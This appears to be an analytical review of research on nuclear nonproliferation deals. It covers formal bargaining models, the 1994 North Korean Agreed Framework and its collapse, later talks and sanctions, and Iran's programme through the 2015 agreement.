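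In *Bargaining over the Bomb*, the political scientist William Spaniel says his own model convinced him that concessions can persuade a state to end its nuclear programme before it has a weapon. He had set out to prove that such offers were bound to fail, after watching Barack Obama urge Iran to accept one in 2009. He had reasoned that states win concessions through power, so a strong state has no reason to make concessions to a weak one that does not yet have the weapon.

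*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019) models two states that bargain repeatedly with no fixed end. One of them, the rising state, can pay to build nuclear weapons, which would strengthen its position in later bargaining. It receives nothing if the other state has a credible threat to attack to prevent this, or if the weapons would cost more than they are worth, because in either case it would not build them. But if the weapons are worth building and the threat of attack is not credible, the other state immediately offers concessions roughly equal to the value of the programme, and the rising state accepts them.

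The deal lasts because breaking it would hurt both states. If the coercer stops making concessions, the target starts building weapons, which uses up money the two could have shared. The concessions therefore have to continue for as long as the restraint does. After a single large concession, the target would have no further reason to comply, because the coercer would have nothing left to withhold.

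Spaniel applies the argument to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine after the Soviet collapse, to Egypt at the time of the Camp David accords, and to three American allies, South Korea, Australia and Japan. If he is right, some states have received aid or protection partly in return for never starting to build nuclear weapons, and a list of nuclear negotiations would not include these cases.

Spaniel must also explain why any state builds the bomb if such deals work. Part of his answer is that the threat of war can change over time. A country exhausted by one war cannot credibly threaten another for a while, but the rising state knows that the threat will return and that the concessions may then stop, so it may do better to build while it can. Spaniel uses this idea to explain the origins of the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry. He also considers bluffing, using the example of Israel's attack on Iraq's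 Osirak reactor, where Iraqi leaders underestimated the danger. Poor inspection is another obstacle, because concessions achieve little if the rising state can build in secret.

### Why is the middle the hardest stage?

*Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), by Andrew Coe and Muhammet Bas, argues that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when other governments believe it is close to success. A late deal must give the target more than an early one. The coercer must also enforce it by threatening immediate conflict, whereas the threat of sanctions is enough to enforce an early deal.

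Bas and Coe also find that no deal is possible unless the alternative is a damaging conflict. *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe's doctoral dissertation (2012), explains why, using an earlier version of the model that he wrote with Bas, which includes war but not sanctions. The coercer is willing to offer enough concessions to secure the target's restraint because a deal spares it the losses of a war. If it would rather live with the bomb than fight, there is no war for a deal to prevent. It might still prefer a generous deal to a war, but it does best by letting the target build the weapon and making smaller concessions along the way.

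The example above can show why the middle stage is difficult. Suppose the target signs a deal and then considers working in secret for a year, which inspectors would have a 50% chance of detecting. That year of cheating is worth 5 to the target early on, because much work remains, 20 in the middle and 40 near the end.

If the punishment is sanctions, a target caught by inspectors loses its payment and goes back to running a sanctioned programme. It therefore loses only the part of the payment above the minimum it would accept. To deter cheating, half of that excess must at least equal the gain from cheating. Early in the programme, a payment of 15 is enough, since it is 10 above the minimum of 5. In the middle of the programme, the payment would have to be 40 above the minimum of 33, or 73 in all, but the coercer will not pay more than 60.

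Near the end of a programme, the coercer can make a stronger threat. Suppose a war would destroy the programme, but the coercer would lose 70 and the target 40. The coercer would not attack in the early or middle stage, when it expects to lose only 35 or 60 by relying on sanctions. But it expects to lose 85 from a late programme, which is more than it would lose in a war, so the threat to attack is believable. A target caught cheating would now lose its whole payment and suffer 40 in damage. With a payment of 40, it would risk losing 80, and half of that equals the gain from cheating. The coercer would pay up to 70 to avoid the war, so a deal is possible again.

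| Invented example | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the programme succeeds | 30% | 55% | 80% |
| Target's minimum price under sanctions | 5 | 33 | 60 |
| Coercer's maximum price under sanctions | 35 | 60 | 85 |
| Strongest believable punishment | Sanctions | Sanctions | War |
| Payment needed to prevent cheating | 15 | 73 | 40 |
| Coercer's maximum, given that punishment | 35 | 60 | 70 |
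| Can a deal last? | Yes | No | Yes |

The middle deal fails even though the coercer would pay nearly twice the target's minimum price. It fails because the target is now more tempted to cheat, while the coercer cannot yet credibly threaten anything worse than sanctions. If inspectors caught 80 per cent of cheating instead of half, a payment of 58 would keep the target honest, and the coercer could afford that.

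The example also shows why late deals are more generous. The threat of war means the target can no longer insist on 60, but it still needs 40 to comply, compared with 15 early on. In Spaniel's basic model, by contrast, a believable threat of war makes concessions unnecessary, but that model assumes each state can see what the other is doing. Bas and Coe's target might escape detection, so it also needs concessions that it would lose if caught.

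Coe's dissertation states the condition for a late deal precisely. Let *λ* be the chance that a cheating target completes the bomb in a given period, *τ* the chance that the coercer detects the work, *C* the combined cost of a war to both states, and *S* the bargaining strength that the target would gain from the bomb. Provided the threat of war is believable, the deal can last if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*C* ≥ *λS*

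The left side is the chance that the coercer discovers the cheating, either through intelligence or because the bomb is finished, multiplied by the most the coercer can take away. The right side is the temptation to cheat. If *C* is 10, *S* is 30 and *τ* is 0.7, a deal holds when *λ* is 0.2, because 7.6 exceeds 6. It fails when *λ* is 0.3, because 7.9 is less than 9. If *τ* rises to 0.9, the deal holds even with *λ* at 0.3.

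This condition means that making war less harmful to the coercer can help by making its threat believable. Once the threat is believable, though, reducing that harm further lowers *C* and leaves the coercer less to offer, which can make a deal impossible. A faster programme also makes the coercer more willing to fight, but beyond some speed the target is too tempted to cheat for a deal to hold. In the model, only better intelligence makes a deal more likely without such a drawback.

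### Waiting for a better offer

The analysis so far assumes that the target considers one stage at a time, but a government that looks ahead may see that later deals offer more. Suppose the coercer offers 15 now, the target expects an offer of 70 later, and reaching that stage will cost it 20 in spending and sanctions. Waiting is the better choice if the target thinks it has a better than even chance of getting that far. Bas and Coe conclude that a state which expects a late offer will refuse an early one.

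The coercer would like to rule out a late offer in advance, but this is hard. Once the programme is advanced, the coercer would rather make concessions than fight, and the target knows it. The prospect of a late deal also weakens the threat of eventual war, which would otherwise help enforce an early deal. Coe's dissertation shows that the possibility of a late deal can therefore make nuclear weapons more likely to spread overall. Some governments might even start a programme mainly to win concessions for stopping it.

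Coe suggests that concern for reputation could solve this problem. The United States deals with many potential nuclear states, and others will notice if it rewards one that broke an early agreement. It may therefore have reason to punish that state even when a new deal would otherwise be the better choice. But a president would then have to explain to voters why he had started an avoidable war.

Bas and Coe tested their predictions against past deals over nuclear programmes and report that the record supports them. Some familiar cases fit. South Korea gave in early to economic pressure, without any threat of war. The 1994 agreement with North Korea and the 2015 agreement with Iran came much later, when both countries had facilities for making fissile material and faced a real possibility of attack. Pakistan's enrichment programme might illustrate the gap between early and late deals, although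 Washington's need for Pakistani help in Afghanistan explains the lack of a deal at least as well.

The historical evidence is thin because there have been few nuclear programmes and even fewer deals. Coe's dissertation adds that much depends on luck, such as when engineers solve a problem and when foreign intelligence finds out, so two similar countries could end up with opposite results. A proper test would need the dates when each programme passed each technical hurdle and when its opponents learned of it, and governments have good reasons to hide both. The finding therefore supports the general pattern better than it supports any precise point at which deals become impossible.

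### Does bargaining power peak early?

According to Volpe's *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), a few dozen states have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities, but most then delayed building a bomb or decided against it. Waiting at this point is risky because the facilities invite sanctions or attack but do not yet provide a deterrent. Volpe argues that some governments wait because the ability to build a bomb, known as latency, helps them extract concessions.

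Allies as well as enemies have used their nuclear programmes to coerce Washington, which reverses the usual roles. In the 1960s, Japan hinted that it might build nuclear weapons while it was pressing the United States to return Okinawa, and Italy did much the same to get more military help. A 1975 CIA study predicted that more states would "exploit their threshold positions".

Such a government faces its own version of Pauly's dilemma. The closer it is to a bomb, the more frightening its threat, but the harder it becomes to convince others that it will stop if they meet its demands. It can make its promise more believable by accepting limits on its breakout capacity, admitting a mediator or taking other steps to build confidence. These steps become harder as the programme grows, partly because a mature programme is difficult to redirect. Volpe therefore thinks that a state's bargaining power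 peaks when it first acquires enrichment or reprocessing technology, and that further progress brings diminishing returns.

Volpe supports this with archives and interviews on Japan, North Korea and Iran. Japan in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 were willing to give assurances while their capabilities were still modest, but by 2007 North Korea was reluctant to disable a much larger programme. Comparing North Korea with itself is useful because the country stays the same. But it had also tested a bomb in 2006, so by 2007 it was being asked to disarm as well as to stop. Volpe also chose episodes in which governments had clearly decided to bargain with their technology, so the cases are better evidence of how such bargaining works than of how often it succeeds.

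Bas and Coe expect the most generous deals when a programme is close to success. This is compatible with Volpe's argument because the two accounts measure different things. Bas and Coe ask how much a coercer must concede, while Volpe asks how much the target gains after subtracting what it gives up to make its promise believable. Suppose a state with its first enrichment plant can obtain concessions worth 40 and gives up 5 to reassure others, leaving it 35. Some years later it can obtain 60, but only by accepting intrusive inspections and scrapping equipment, a loss of 30. The coercer then concedes more, but the target is left with only 30.

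Their stages also overlap. Coe's dissertation gives enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium as an example of the hurdle between a programme's early and late stages. Volpe's peak would then fall at the start of the late stage, where Bas and Coe also expect the target's leverage to jump. They still seem to disagree about what follows. A government that accepts Bas and Coe's account might continue its programme in the hope of larger concessions, whereas Volpe would advise it to settle. The formula in Coe's dissertation partly supports Volpe, because a programme that could succeed too quickly makes any deal unenforceable.

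### What the models leave out

These models usually have one coercer and one target. Real negotiations often involve several governments, each of which would prefer the others to fund and enforce the deal. Sharing that burden was one reason for the superpower cooperation that Coe and Vaynman describe, according to a forum published by ISSF. This problem probably affects early deals more than late ones, because sanctions work best when many countries join in, while a single government can threaten an attack. That government may also be less patient than the rest. Israel, for example, bombed Osirak at a stage when few others would have gone to war.

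The models also treat each government as a single decision-maker. Volpe finds that domestic politics helps determine whether a promise lasts. Japan's assurances grew stronger because its governing coalitions came to depend on remaining non-nuclear, while factional conflict in Tehran weakened Iran's assurances for years. The coercer has domestic opponents too, and a president's successor may refuse to honour the deal.

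Finally, the models assume that the coercer can offer something worth as much to the target as the bomb. This is plausible when a government wants security and an ally can offer protection, but less so when leaders want status, or when scientists and officers want to keep their programme. A pause also does not always mean that a government is willing to bargain. Some governments stop short of a bomb because they have not decided whether they want one, and others because their engineers are stuck or their managers are incompetent. A coercer that mistakes such a delay for restraint may make concessions in return for a pause that would have happened anyway.

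## What did talks with North Korea achieve before they failed?

When the United States began serious negotiations with North Korea in 1993, the weapons programme was already well past the stage when deals are easiest to reach. North Korea had a working reactor, a plant for separating plutonium and two much larger reactors under construction. An agreement in 1994 stopped work at all of them for eight years. It then collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Scholars still disagree about whether the deal was bound to fail or the United States let it fail.

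### What each side promised in 1994

The small reactor at the Yongbyon nuclear centre started up in 1986. It could produce 5 megawatts of electricity, enough for the local town, and about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly one bomb's worth. *North Korea's Choice* (Hecker, Lee and Braun, 2010) explains why the design suited a poor country that wanted a bomb. The reactor ran on natural uranium, which North Korea has plenty of, so it needed no enrichment plant. Its spent fuel corrodes in storage, which gave the government a civilian reason to reprocess it.

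When the Soviet Union collapsed, North Korea lost its aid and its guaranteed markets, and its leaders began to look for better relations with Washington. They admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992, but the inspectors' measurements did not match what the government had declared. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and in May 1994 it began unloading fuel from the reactor. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, talks resumed, and the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October.

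North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant and eventually to dismantle them. In return it would get two light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, which are much less convenient for making bombs. It would also get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was ready, and gradual steps towards normal relations. The United States, Japan and South Korea set up a consortium, KEDO, to build the new reactors.

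Neither side wanted to go first, so the negotiators paired each North Korean step with one by the consortium. *Normalization by Other Means* (Lawrence, 2020) sets out the sequence, which the table below simplifies.

| North Korea's step | The consortium's step |
|---|---|
| Freeze the plants and put the spent fuel under IAEA watch | Provide an American letter of assurance and start the oil deliveries |
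| Admit routine inspections | Set up KEDO and sign the reactor contract |
| Comply fully with the IAEA, including at a suspected waste site | Build much of the first reactor, without its key nuclear parts |
| Send 8,000 spent fuel rods abroad | Deliver the key nuclear parts |
| Start dismantling the old plants | Finish the first reactor |
| Finish dismantling them | Finish the second reactor |

The third pair was a compromise. American law barred delivering nuclear components to a country in breach of its IAEA obligations, and North Korea refused to let inspectors investigate its past until it saw real construction. The American delegation therefore asked experts in Washington how much of a reactor a builder could finish without the nuclear components.

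North Korea froze its nuclear plants under the 1994 Agreed Framework, but the later steps, which were the disputed inspections, the removal of the fuel rods and the dismantling of the plants, never happened. *Critical Analysis of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2002) quotes Thomas Hubbard, an American ambassador who had worked on the deal, as saying in December 2001 that it had done what it was designed to do, which was to freeze the existing programme.

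### How much plutonium did the freeze prevent?

The highest estimates assume that North Korea would have finished its two large reactors. *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea* (Albright and Higgins, 2000) estimates that all three reactors could have been running by about 2000. The reactors would then have produced 210 to 280 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for 40 to 55 bombs. By 2007 the total would have reached 1,700 to 2,400 kilograms.

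That forecast was for a freeze lasting until 2007, but the freeze ended in December 2002. Two or three years of output from all three reactors would have been 420 to 840 kilograms of plutonium. This is consistent with a CIA estimate, reported at the time, that without the deal North Korea would have had enough plutonium for about 100 bombs by 2002.

Sokolski (2002), in *Beyond the Agreed Framework*, doubted that the large reactors were so close to completion. The larger one did not yet have all its outer walls, and inspectors had noticed in 1994 that the other lacked important parts. If neither had worked, the freeze would have prevented only the production of what the small reactor could make in eight years, at most about 48 kilograms of plutonium, or nine bombs at 5 kilograms each. The freeze also kept another 25 to 30 kilograms locked in the stored fuel rods. Even on this cautious estimate,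 it stopped North Korea from building a small arsenal in the 1990s.

Some of the deal's effects outlasted it. The director of Yongbyon told visiting American scientists that his staff had maintained the small reactor throughout the freeze, and they restarted it within weeks of the collapse. They had done nothing to preserve the 50-megawatt reactor. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) reports that by 2007 it and the 200-megawatt reactor were probably beyond saving. Their deterioration turned part of the freeze into a rollback. In 2010 Hecker and colleagues estimated North Korea's entire plutonium stock at 24 to 42 kilograms, less than the two large reactors could have made in three months.

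Critics in Congress objected that the new light-water reactors would produce enough plutonium for 65 bombs a year. Albright and Higgins accepted that figure but argued that North Korea could not easily use the plutonium. It had no plant that could reprocess this kind of fuel and had promised not to build one, and a large enough plant would have been hard to hide. KEDO could also require North Korea to send the spent fuel abroad.

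### Late reactors and secret centrifuges

The United States soon fell behind on its commitments. In his letter of assurances, Bill Clinton had promised to use the full powers of his office to "facilitate" the financing of the reactors, but he had not promised to pay for them. Congress then barred any American money for their construction, and the administration assured Congress that contributions to KEDO would not exceed $30 million a year. South Korea and Japan had to pay most of the cost. The oil often arrived late, and by 2000 the first reactor was not due to start until 2007.

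Meanwhile North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, which it had renounced in a 1992 declaration with South Korea. The start date matters because an early start would suggest that North Korea never meant to keep the bargain. A Japanese press report, based on a defector's account, placed Pakistani engineers in the country in 1994. The journalist Seymour Hersh, cited in the *NRDC Nuclear Notebook*, described a CIA report that Pakistan supplied centrifuges in 1997. In 2002 the CIA publicly estimated that the effort to build a centrifuge programme had begun only about two years earlier. Lawrence and Hecker favour the late 1990s, by which time the reactor project was in obvious trouble.

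Relations came close to a breakthrough in October 2000, when a senior North Korean general visited the White House and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright went to Pyongyang. George W. Bush took office three months later, and his administration disliked the deal. In October 2002 it accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. KEDO stopped the oil that December. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, restarted the reactor and reprocessed the stored fuel. KEDO suspended construction at the end of 2003 and cancelled the project in May 2006. North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October.

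Hecker and colleagues call the confrontation "disastrous". In their view, the United States gave up a freeze that kept North Korea from building a plutonium bomb within months, out of concern about a uranium bomb that was many years away. Sokolski argued at the time that the freeze was already losing its value, because enrichment might give North Korea as many as 30 bombs before 2009. He overestimated the pace, since in 2010 Hecker's team still saw no convincing evidence of anything beyond exploratory work. But Hecker's team underestimated the threat. By 2016 Braun and colleagues were describing an enrichment programme at Yongbyon itself. The Bush administration was right to worry about enrichment, but it had no plan for what North Korea would do with the plutonium once the deal ended.

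### Was it appeasement?

Many American critics thought the deal was wrong from the start. According to a Hoover Institution essay, it overlooked a flagrant treaty violation, left open whether North Korea already had a bomb's worth of plutonium, and rewarded the offender with a modern power station. Senator John McCain objected in 1995 that North Korea would not have to start dismantling anything until it had a working reactor worth $2 billion. These critics later took the centrifuges as confirmation that Pyongyang had been buying time.

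Both sides in Congress were puzzled that North Korea insisted on light-water reactors, which it could neither fuel nor run without foreign help. If it wanted electricity, coal-fired plants would have been cheaper, quicker to build and easier to connect to its feeble grid. Lawrence argues that North Korea wanted this dependence because its plutonium was the only reason the United States was talking to it. Once the plutonium was gone, a written promise of friendship would be worth little, so North Korea needed the Americans to do something that would be hard to abandon.

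A nuclear power station commits its owner and its suppliers to a long relationship. About 70 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant, and investors recover that money only if the plant runs for decades. During that time, the owner needs imported fuel, spare parts, safety advice and insurance. The suppliers gain leverage, because they could shut down much of North Korea's industry if it returned to making bombs. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, told Lawrence that the project would have left the United States "hardwired in".

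This explains why North Korea risked the whole deal over who would supply the reactors. It wanted them from the United States, and feared that South Korean ones would look like an investment in reunification under Seoul. It also explains why the delays mattered. A late payment is still worth having, but if the reactors were meant to show that America was committed, Congress's refusal to pay for them showed the opposite. Lawrence therefore sees the centrifuges as a hedge against the deal collapsing. He asks why a government bent on cheating would have let its nearly finished plutonium complex rot in exchange for a uranium programme that barely existed.

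His account of why North Korea wanted the reactors has weaknesses. Two of the American officials he interviewed, Mitchell Reiss and Gary Samore, saw the reactors as an odd demand and blamed cheating for the collapse. There are no North Korean archives to settle what Pyongyang intended. According to Hecker and colleagues, Kim Il-sung had also asked the Soviet Union for two light-water reactors in 1985 because he wanted electricity. He had no American commitment to secure at that point, so the demand came at least partly from a wish for electricity.

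Lawrence also insists that the reactors cannot be both a reward and a commitment, which seems too strict, because a reactor can supply power and also bind its builder. His evidence does make it unlikely that North Korea planned from the start to keep its plutonium route to a bomb open. Whether it would have given up its last fuel rods is unknown, because the consortium never got far enough to ask for them.

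### The 2005 statement and a bank in Macau

In August 2003, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea joined the United States and North Korea in new negotiations, the Six-Party Talks. In a joint statement on 19 September 2005, North Korea agreed to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking North Korea.

That same month the US Treasury acted against Banco Delta Asia, a Macau bank it accused of laundering money for North Korea, and $25 million of North Korean funds were frozen. The sum was small, but Hecker and colleagues say the move convinced Pyongyang that its relationship with Washington had not fundamentally changed. The talks stalled. North Korea fired a series of missiles in July 2006 and tested a nuclear device three months later.

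The Treasury may well have been right about the bank. But imposing a penalty for one offence while diplomats were promising to end the hostility over another made the promise hard to believe. Pauly calls this problem a lack of coercive assurance. Releasing the money then proved unexpectedly difficult. Under a new agreement in February 2007, North Korea was to shut down its reactor, but it did so only in July, after the funds had been returned.

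For about a year, North Korea worked to disable its Yongbyon plants in step with deliveries from the other governments. American experts supervised the work, and by its own count North Korea had completed ten of the twelve measures when Hecker visited in February 2008. It had slowed the removal of fuel to 30 rods a day so that the deliveries could catch up. In June it blew up the reactor's cooling tower. The talks collapsed that December because North Korea would not accept the proposed verification rules, and in 2009 it tested a second bomb.

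These measures were easier to reverse than the effects of eight years of neglect had been. After its first test, North Korea also demanded more, asking to be treated as a nuclear state and to discuss mutual disarmament. A smaller deal in 2012, which offered food aid in return for a freeze, collapsed within weeks when North Korea launched a rocket.

### How China softened the sanctions

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme in 2006 and tightened them after later tests. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) describes how the resolutions of 2016 and 2017 went much further, banning exports such as coal and iron and restricting oil imports.

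China voted for these resolutions, but North Korea relied on it for trade, food and fuel. *China's Diplomatic Leverage on North Korean Provocations* (Lee, 2023) records a long series of Chinese offers. In October 2005, a month after the freeze in Macau, Hu Jintao promised $2 billion over five years, 80 times the frozen sum. China offered more economic support after the 2009 test, and the two governments planned joint economic zones on their border.

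China usually wanted North Korea to attend talks or refrain from further tests in return for aid. But it also wanted a stable neighbour, and cutting enough trade to make North Korea choose between the bomb and economic survival would have risked instability. China's leverage was limited anyway. In 2012 it told Kim Jong-un that he could visit only if he held off a third nuclear test. He refused, and carried out the test in February 2013. The United States, which was most willing to punish North Korea, had little trade left to cut.

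### Do tests fall while talks are under way?

In *25 Years of Negotiations and Provocations*, Collins counted official talks between the United States and North Korea from 1990 to 2017, along with North Korean missile tests, nuclear tests and armed incidents. She found that these provocations were less common when the two governments were negotiating. The last column below divides her counts by the length of each period.

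| Period | Talks | Provocations | Provocations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 1990–Jan 1993 | 7 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Jan 1993–Jul 1994 | 19 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Jul 1994–Jan 2001 | 109 | 24 | 3.7 |
| Jan 2001–Jan 2009 | 64 | 27 | 3.4 |
| Jan 2009–Dec 2011 | 3 | 17 | 5.8 |
| Dec 2011–Jan 2017 | 2 | 63 | 12.4 |

The link between talks and fewer provocations comes mostly from the years after 2009, when talks nearly stopped and tests multiplied. But a new leader from late 2011 and new missiles that needed testing may also have contributed to the increase. The link is hard to see before 2009. Talks were about seven times as frequent in 1994–2001 as in 1990–93, yet provocations rose slightly. The count also leaves out secret meetings, and North Korea was not necessarily showing restraint when it was quiet. It began its enrichment work during the busiest years of diplomacy.

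Lee used a statistical model for event counts to study meetings between senior Chinese and North Korean officials from 1995 to 2019. More meetings were associated with fewer missile tests, but only summits between the top leaders were associated with fewer nuclear tests. The second result is based on only six nuclear tests. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since China sometimes withheld meetings because of tests, as in 2012.

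Hess (2018), in *Why Does North Korea Engage in Provocations?*, compared 88 provocations between 2012 and 2016 with 257 events that might have triggered them. According to a summary in Peace Science Digest, many of those events drew no response, while one provocation was often followed by smaller ones. Hess could not test the effect of negotiations because there were too few in those years. The studies are consistent with talks restraining testing, but none of them can show that they do.

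### Hanoi and after

Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un met in Singapore in June 2018 and endorsed the "denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", but their governments understood the phrase differently. NCNK's *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy* quotes a North Korean official who said in 2013 that it meant removing the American nuclear threat, and that North Korea would disarm later as part of a worldwide effort.

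Before its second summit with the United States, in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea offered to dismantle Yongbyon in exchange for economic measures. South Korea hoped to build railways and power lines across the border, which would have tied the North to its neighbours much as the reactors were meant to. Sanctions prohibited the work, but anonymous reports suggested that Washington was considering waivers. The summit ended without a deal. Accounts differ, but Lawrence says that in nearly all of them the Trump administration went back to demanding disarmament before any rewards. The interim deal also had a drawback for Washington, because closing Yongbyon would have left North Korea's existing bombs and missiles untouched.

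By the end of 2020 North Korea had not tested a nuclear weapon for three years, but Millar and colleagues note that it was still producing highly enriched uranium and had paraded a large new intercontinental missile. In September 2022 Kim declared his country's nuclear status irreversible. In March 2024 Russia, which had voted for the UN sanctions, used its veto to end the expert panel that monitored them.

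## What have sanctions, talks and force changed in Iran's nuclear programme?

North Korea tested a bomb within four years of its agreement collapsing. The United States abandoned its agreement with Iran in 2018 and has twice joined Israel in attacking Iran since June 2025, but nobody has shown that Iran has built a nuclear weapon, and the Iranian government says it does not want one. IAEA inspectors regularly measured most of Iran's nuclear programme until the first attack, so outsiders can compare how it changed under sanctions and under agreements. They know much less about the effects of the attacks.

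In the table below, entries up to 2020 mostly follow Pauly. The 2025 stockpile figures are the IAEA's, as reported in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

| Phase | Enrichment | Stockpile | Centrifuges | Inspectors' access | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–05: halt of weapons work | Suspended | Negligible | Test machines | Wider than the law required | No usable material yet |
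| 2006–12: UN and Western sanctions | Up to 20% | Several tonnes, mostly below 5% | About 19,000 by 2013 | Declared sites | Two to three months by 2013 |
| 2013–15: interim deal | Up to 5% | 20% material diluted or converted | No new ones | More frequent visits | Two to three months |
| 2016–18: the 2015 agreement | 3.67% | 300 kg at most | About 6,000 | Plants, mills and workshops | About a year |
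| 2018–20: US withdrawal | Rose to about 4.5% | Above the limit | Restarted at Fordow | Largely unchanged | Falling |
| 2021–June 2025: advance to 60% | Up to 60% | 440.9 kg at 60%, 8,599.6 kg at lower levels | Three plants, faster models | Near-daily visits, narrower rights | Under a week |
| June 2025: Israeli and US strikes | Unknown | Unknown | One plant destroyed, two badly damaged | Undamaged sites only | Unknown |
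| September 2025: UN sanctions return | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Undamaged sites only | Unknown |
| From 28 February 2026: war | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Bushehr power station only | Unknown |

### The halt of 2003

Iran secretly began work on uranium enrichment in 1985, while Iraq was attacking Iranian troops with chemical weapons. Two years later it bought centrifuge designs from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology to several governments. Iranian documents that Israeli agents stole in 2018 show that Iran's leaders approved the AMAD Plan, a $100 million project to build five nuclear warheads, in about 1999. They wanted to test a device by 2003.

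In August 2002 satellite images exposed an enrichment plant at Natanz, and in spring 2003 American troops conquered neighbouring Iraq in three weeks. That autumn Iran suspended enrichment, accepted wider inspections and secretly closed the AMAD Plan. Pauly attributes the retreat to fear of an invasion. He concedes that the retreat does not fit his theory, because the Bush administration had given Iran no assurance that concessions would keep it safe.

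The retreat was also partial. Iran kept the project's staff together and continued research that it could pass off as civilian. The IAEA later reported that computer modelling of a nuclear device went on until 2009.

Britain, France and Germany tried to turn the suspension into a lasting agreement by offering trade. The United States stayed out of the talks, and George W. Bush insisted that Iran give up enrichment altogether. Iran had little reason to think that a European deal would restrain Washington, and it began restarting its plants in August 2005. But its fear of invasion had probably also faded by then, because the American army was busy in Iraq.

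### Sanctions from 2006 to 2012

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the first UN sanctions followed that December. They did little damage. Iran's economic growth slowed from 5.7 to 4.1 per cent by 2009, and its engineers kept installing centrifuges. Stuxnet, a cyberattack that began damaging the centrifuges in late 2009, only interrupted this expansion.

The sanctions that did serious economic damage came after June 2010, when a UN resolution linked Iran's oil revenue to its nuclear work. On that basis, the European Union banned Iranian oil in 2012. It also cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments. The United States threatened to shut out any foreign bank that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran's crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, the rial lost 56 per cent of its value between 2012 and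 2014, and inflation reached 40 per cent.

During these years Iran began enriching to 20 per cent and opened a second enrichment plant, built inside a mountain at Fordow. Judged by the IAEA's measurements, the sanctions failed, but they gave negotiators something to trade away.

### How the 2015 agreement worked

American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in the summer of 2012, and an interim deal followed in November 2013. Under it, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent, diluted its 20 per cent uranium and installed no new centrifuges. In return it got access to $7 billion of its frozen money. These limits gave the negotiators time to work on a final agreement, and they extended their deadline twice. In July 2015 Iran concluded that agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

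Iran had to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, send nearly all its enriched uranium abroad and redesign a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for weapons. The main limits ran for different periods.

| Provision | Duration |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 older centrifuges enriching uranium, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment to 3.67% at most, a 300 kg stockpile, no enrichment at Fordow | 15 years |
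| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore from mines and mills | 25 years |
| Iran's NPT promise not to build nuclear weapons | Permanent |

Inspectors monitored the declared plants and tracked uranium from the mills and centrifuge parts from the workshops. To build a secret plant, Iran would therefore have had to hide its supply chain too. If Iran refused access to an undeclared site, the parties had 24 days to settle the dispute.

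Iran had to remove the equipment and uranium before sanctions were lifted. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that it had done so. That day the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear-related sanctions, and the earlier UN resolutions ended. But Congress had written most of the American sanctions into law, so Barack Obama could only waive them for up to a year at a time. The president was to ask Congress to repeal them in 2023 if Iran was still complying.

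The other governments had a safeguard known as snapback. Any of them could complain to the Security Council that Iran was seriously in breach, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them off. Russia and China, which could normally veto sanctions on Iran, could not stop their return if a Western permanent member vetoed that resolution. The right to use snapback expired in October 2025.

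### Why did Iran agree?

Financial pressure alone did not produce concessions from Iran after 2018, though it is the obvious explanation for those of 2013–15. Iran's oil sales were collapsing when the secret talks began, and Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after campaigning for relief from sanctions. At the low point before those concessions, Iran was exporting just over a million barrels of oil a day. After the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, exports eventually fell below half a million, but Iran expanded its programme.

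Pauly treats this as close to a natural experiment, but the comparison is imperfect because the United States also demanded much more the second time. Its twelve demands covered missiles and Iran's allies in the region as well as nuclear work. Iran may have refused because of the added demands, whether or not it trusted American promises.

The decision to let Iran keep some enrichment probably mattered more than Pauly suggests. In August 2013 American negotiators offered to consider very limited enrichment under close inspection, and they reached an interim deal three months later. Pauly points out that an offer in 2006 had already raised the possibility of an Iranian enrichment plant. Richard Nephew, who worked on the sanctions, told him that Iran had "pocketed" this concession long before. But the 2006 offer required Iran to stop enriching first and promised only to review the matter later.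 No American government has reached an agreement with Iran while insisting on zero enrichment.

Rouhani's election sped up the talks but cannot have started them, because the channel in Oman had opened a year earlier under his hard-line predecessor, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad.

Pauly credits Obama's officials with making the promise of sanctions relief believable. They separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles, terrorism and human rights, and listed in detail who would benefit from relief. Washington had officially penalised Iran's central bank for money laundering, but a deal that left the bank isolated would have been worth little to Tehran. So the negotiators kept the money-laundering label while releasing the bank's foreign assets and reconnecting it to SWIFT.

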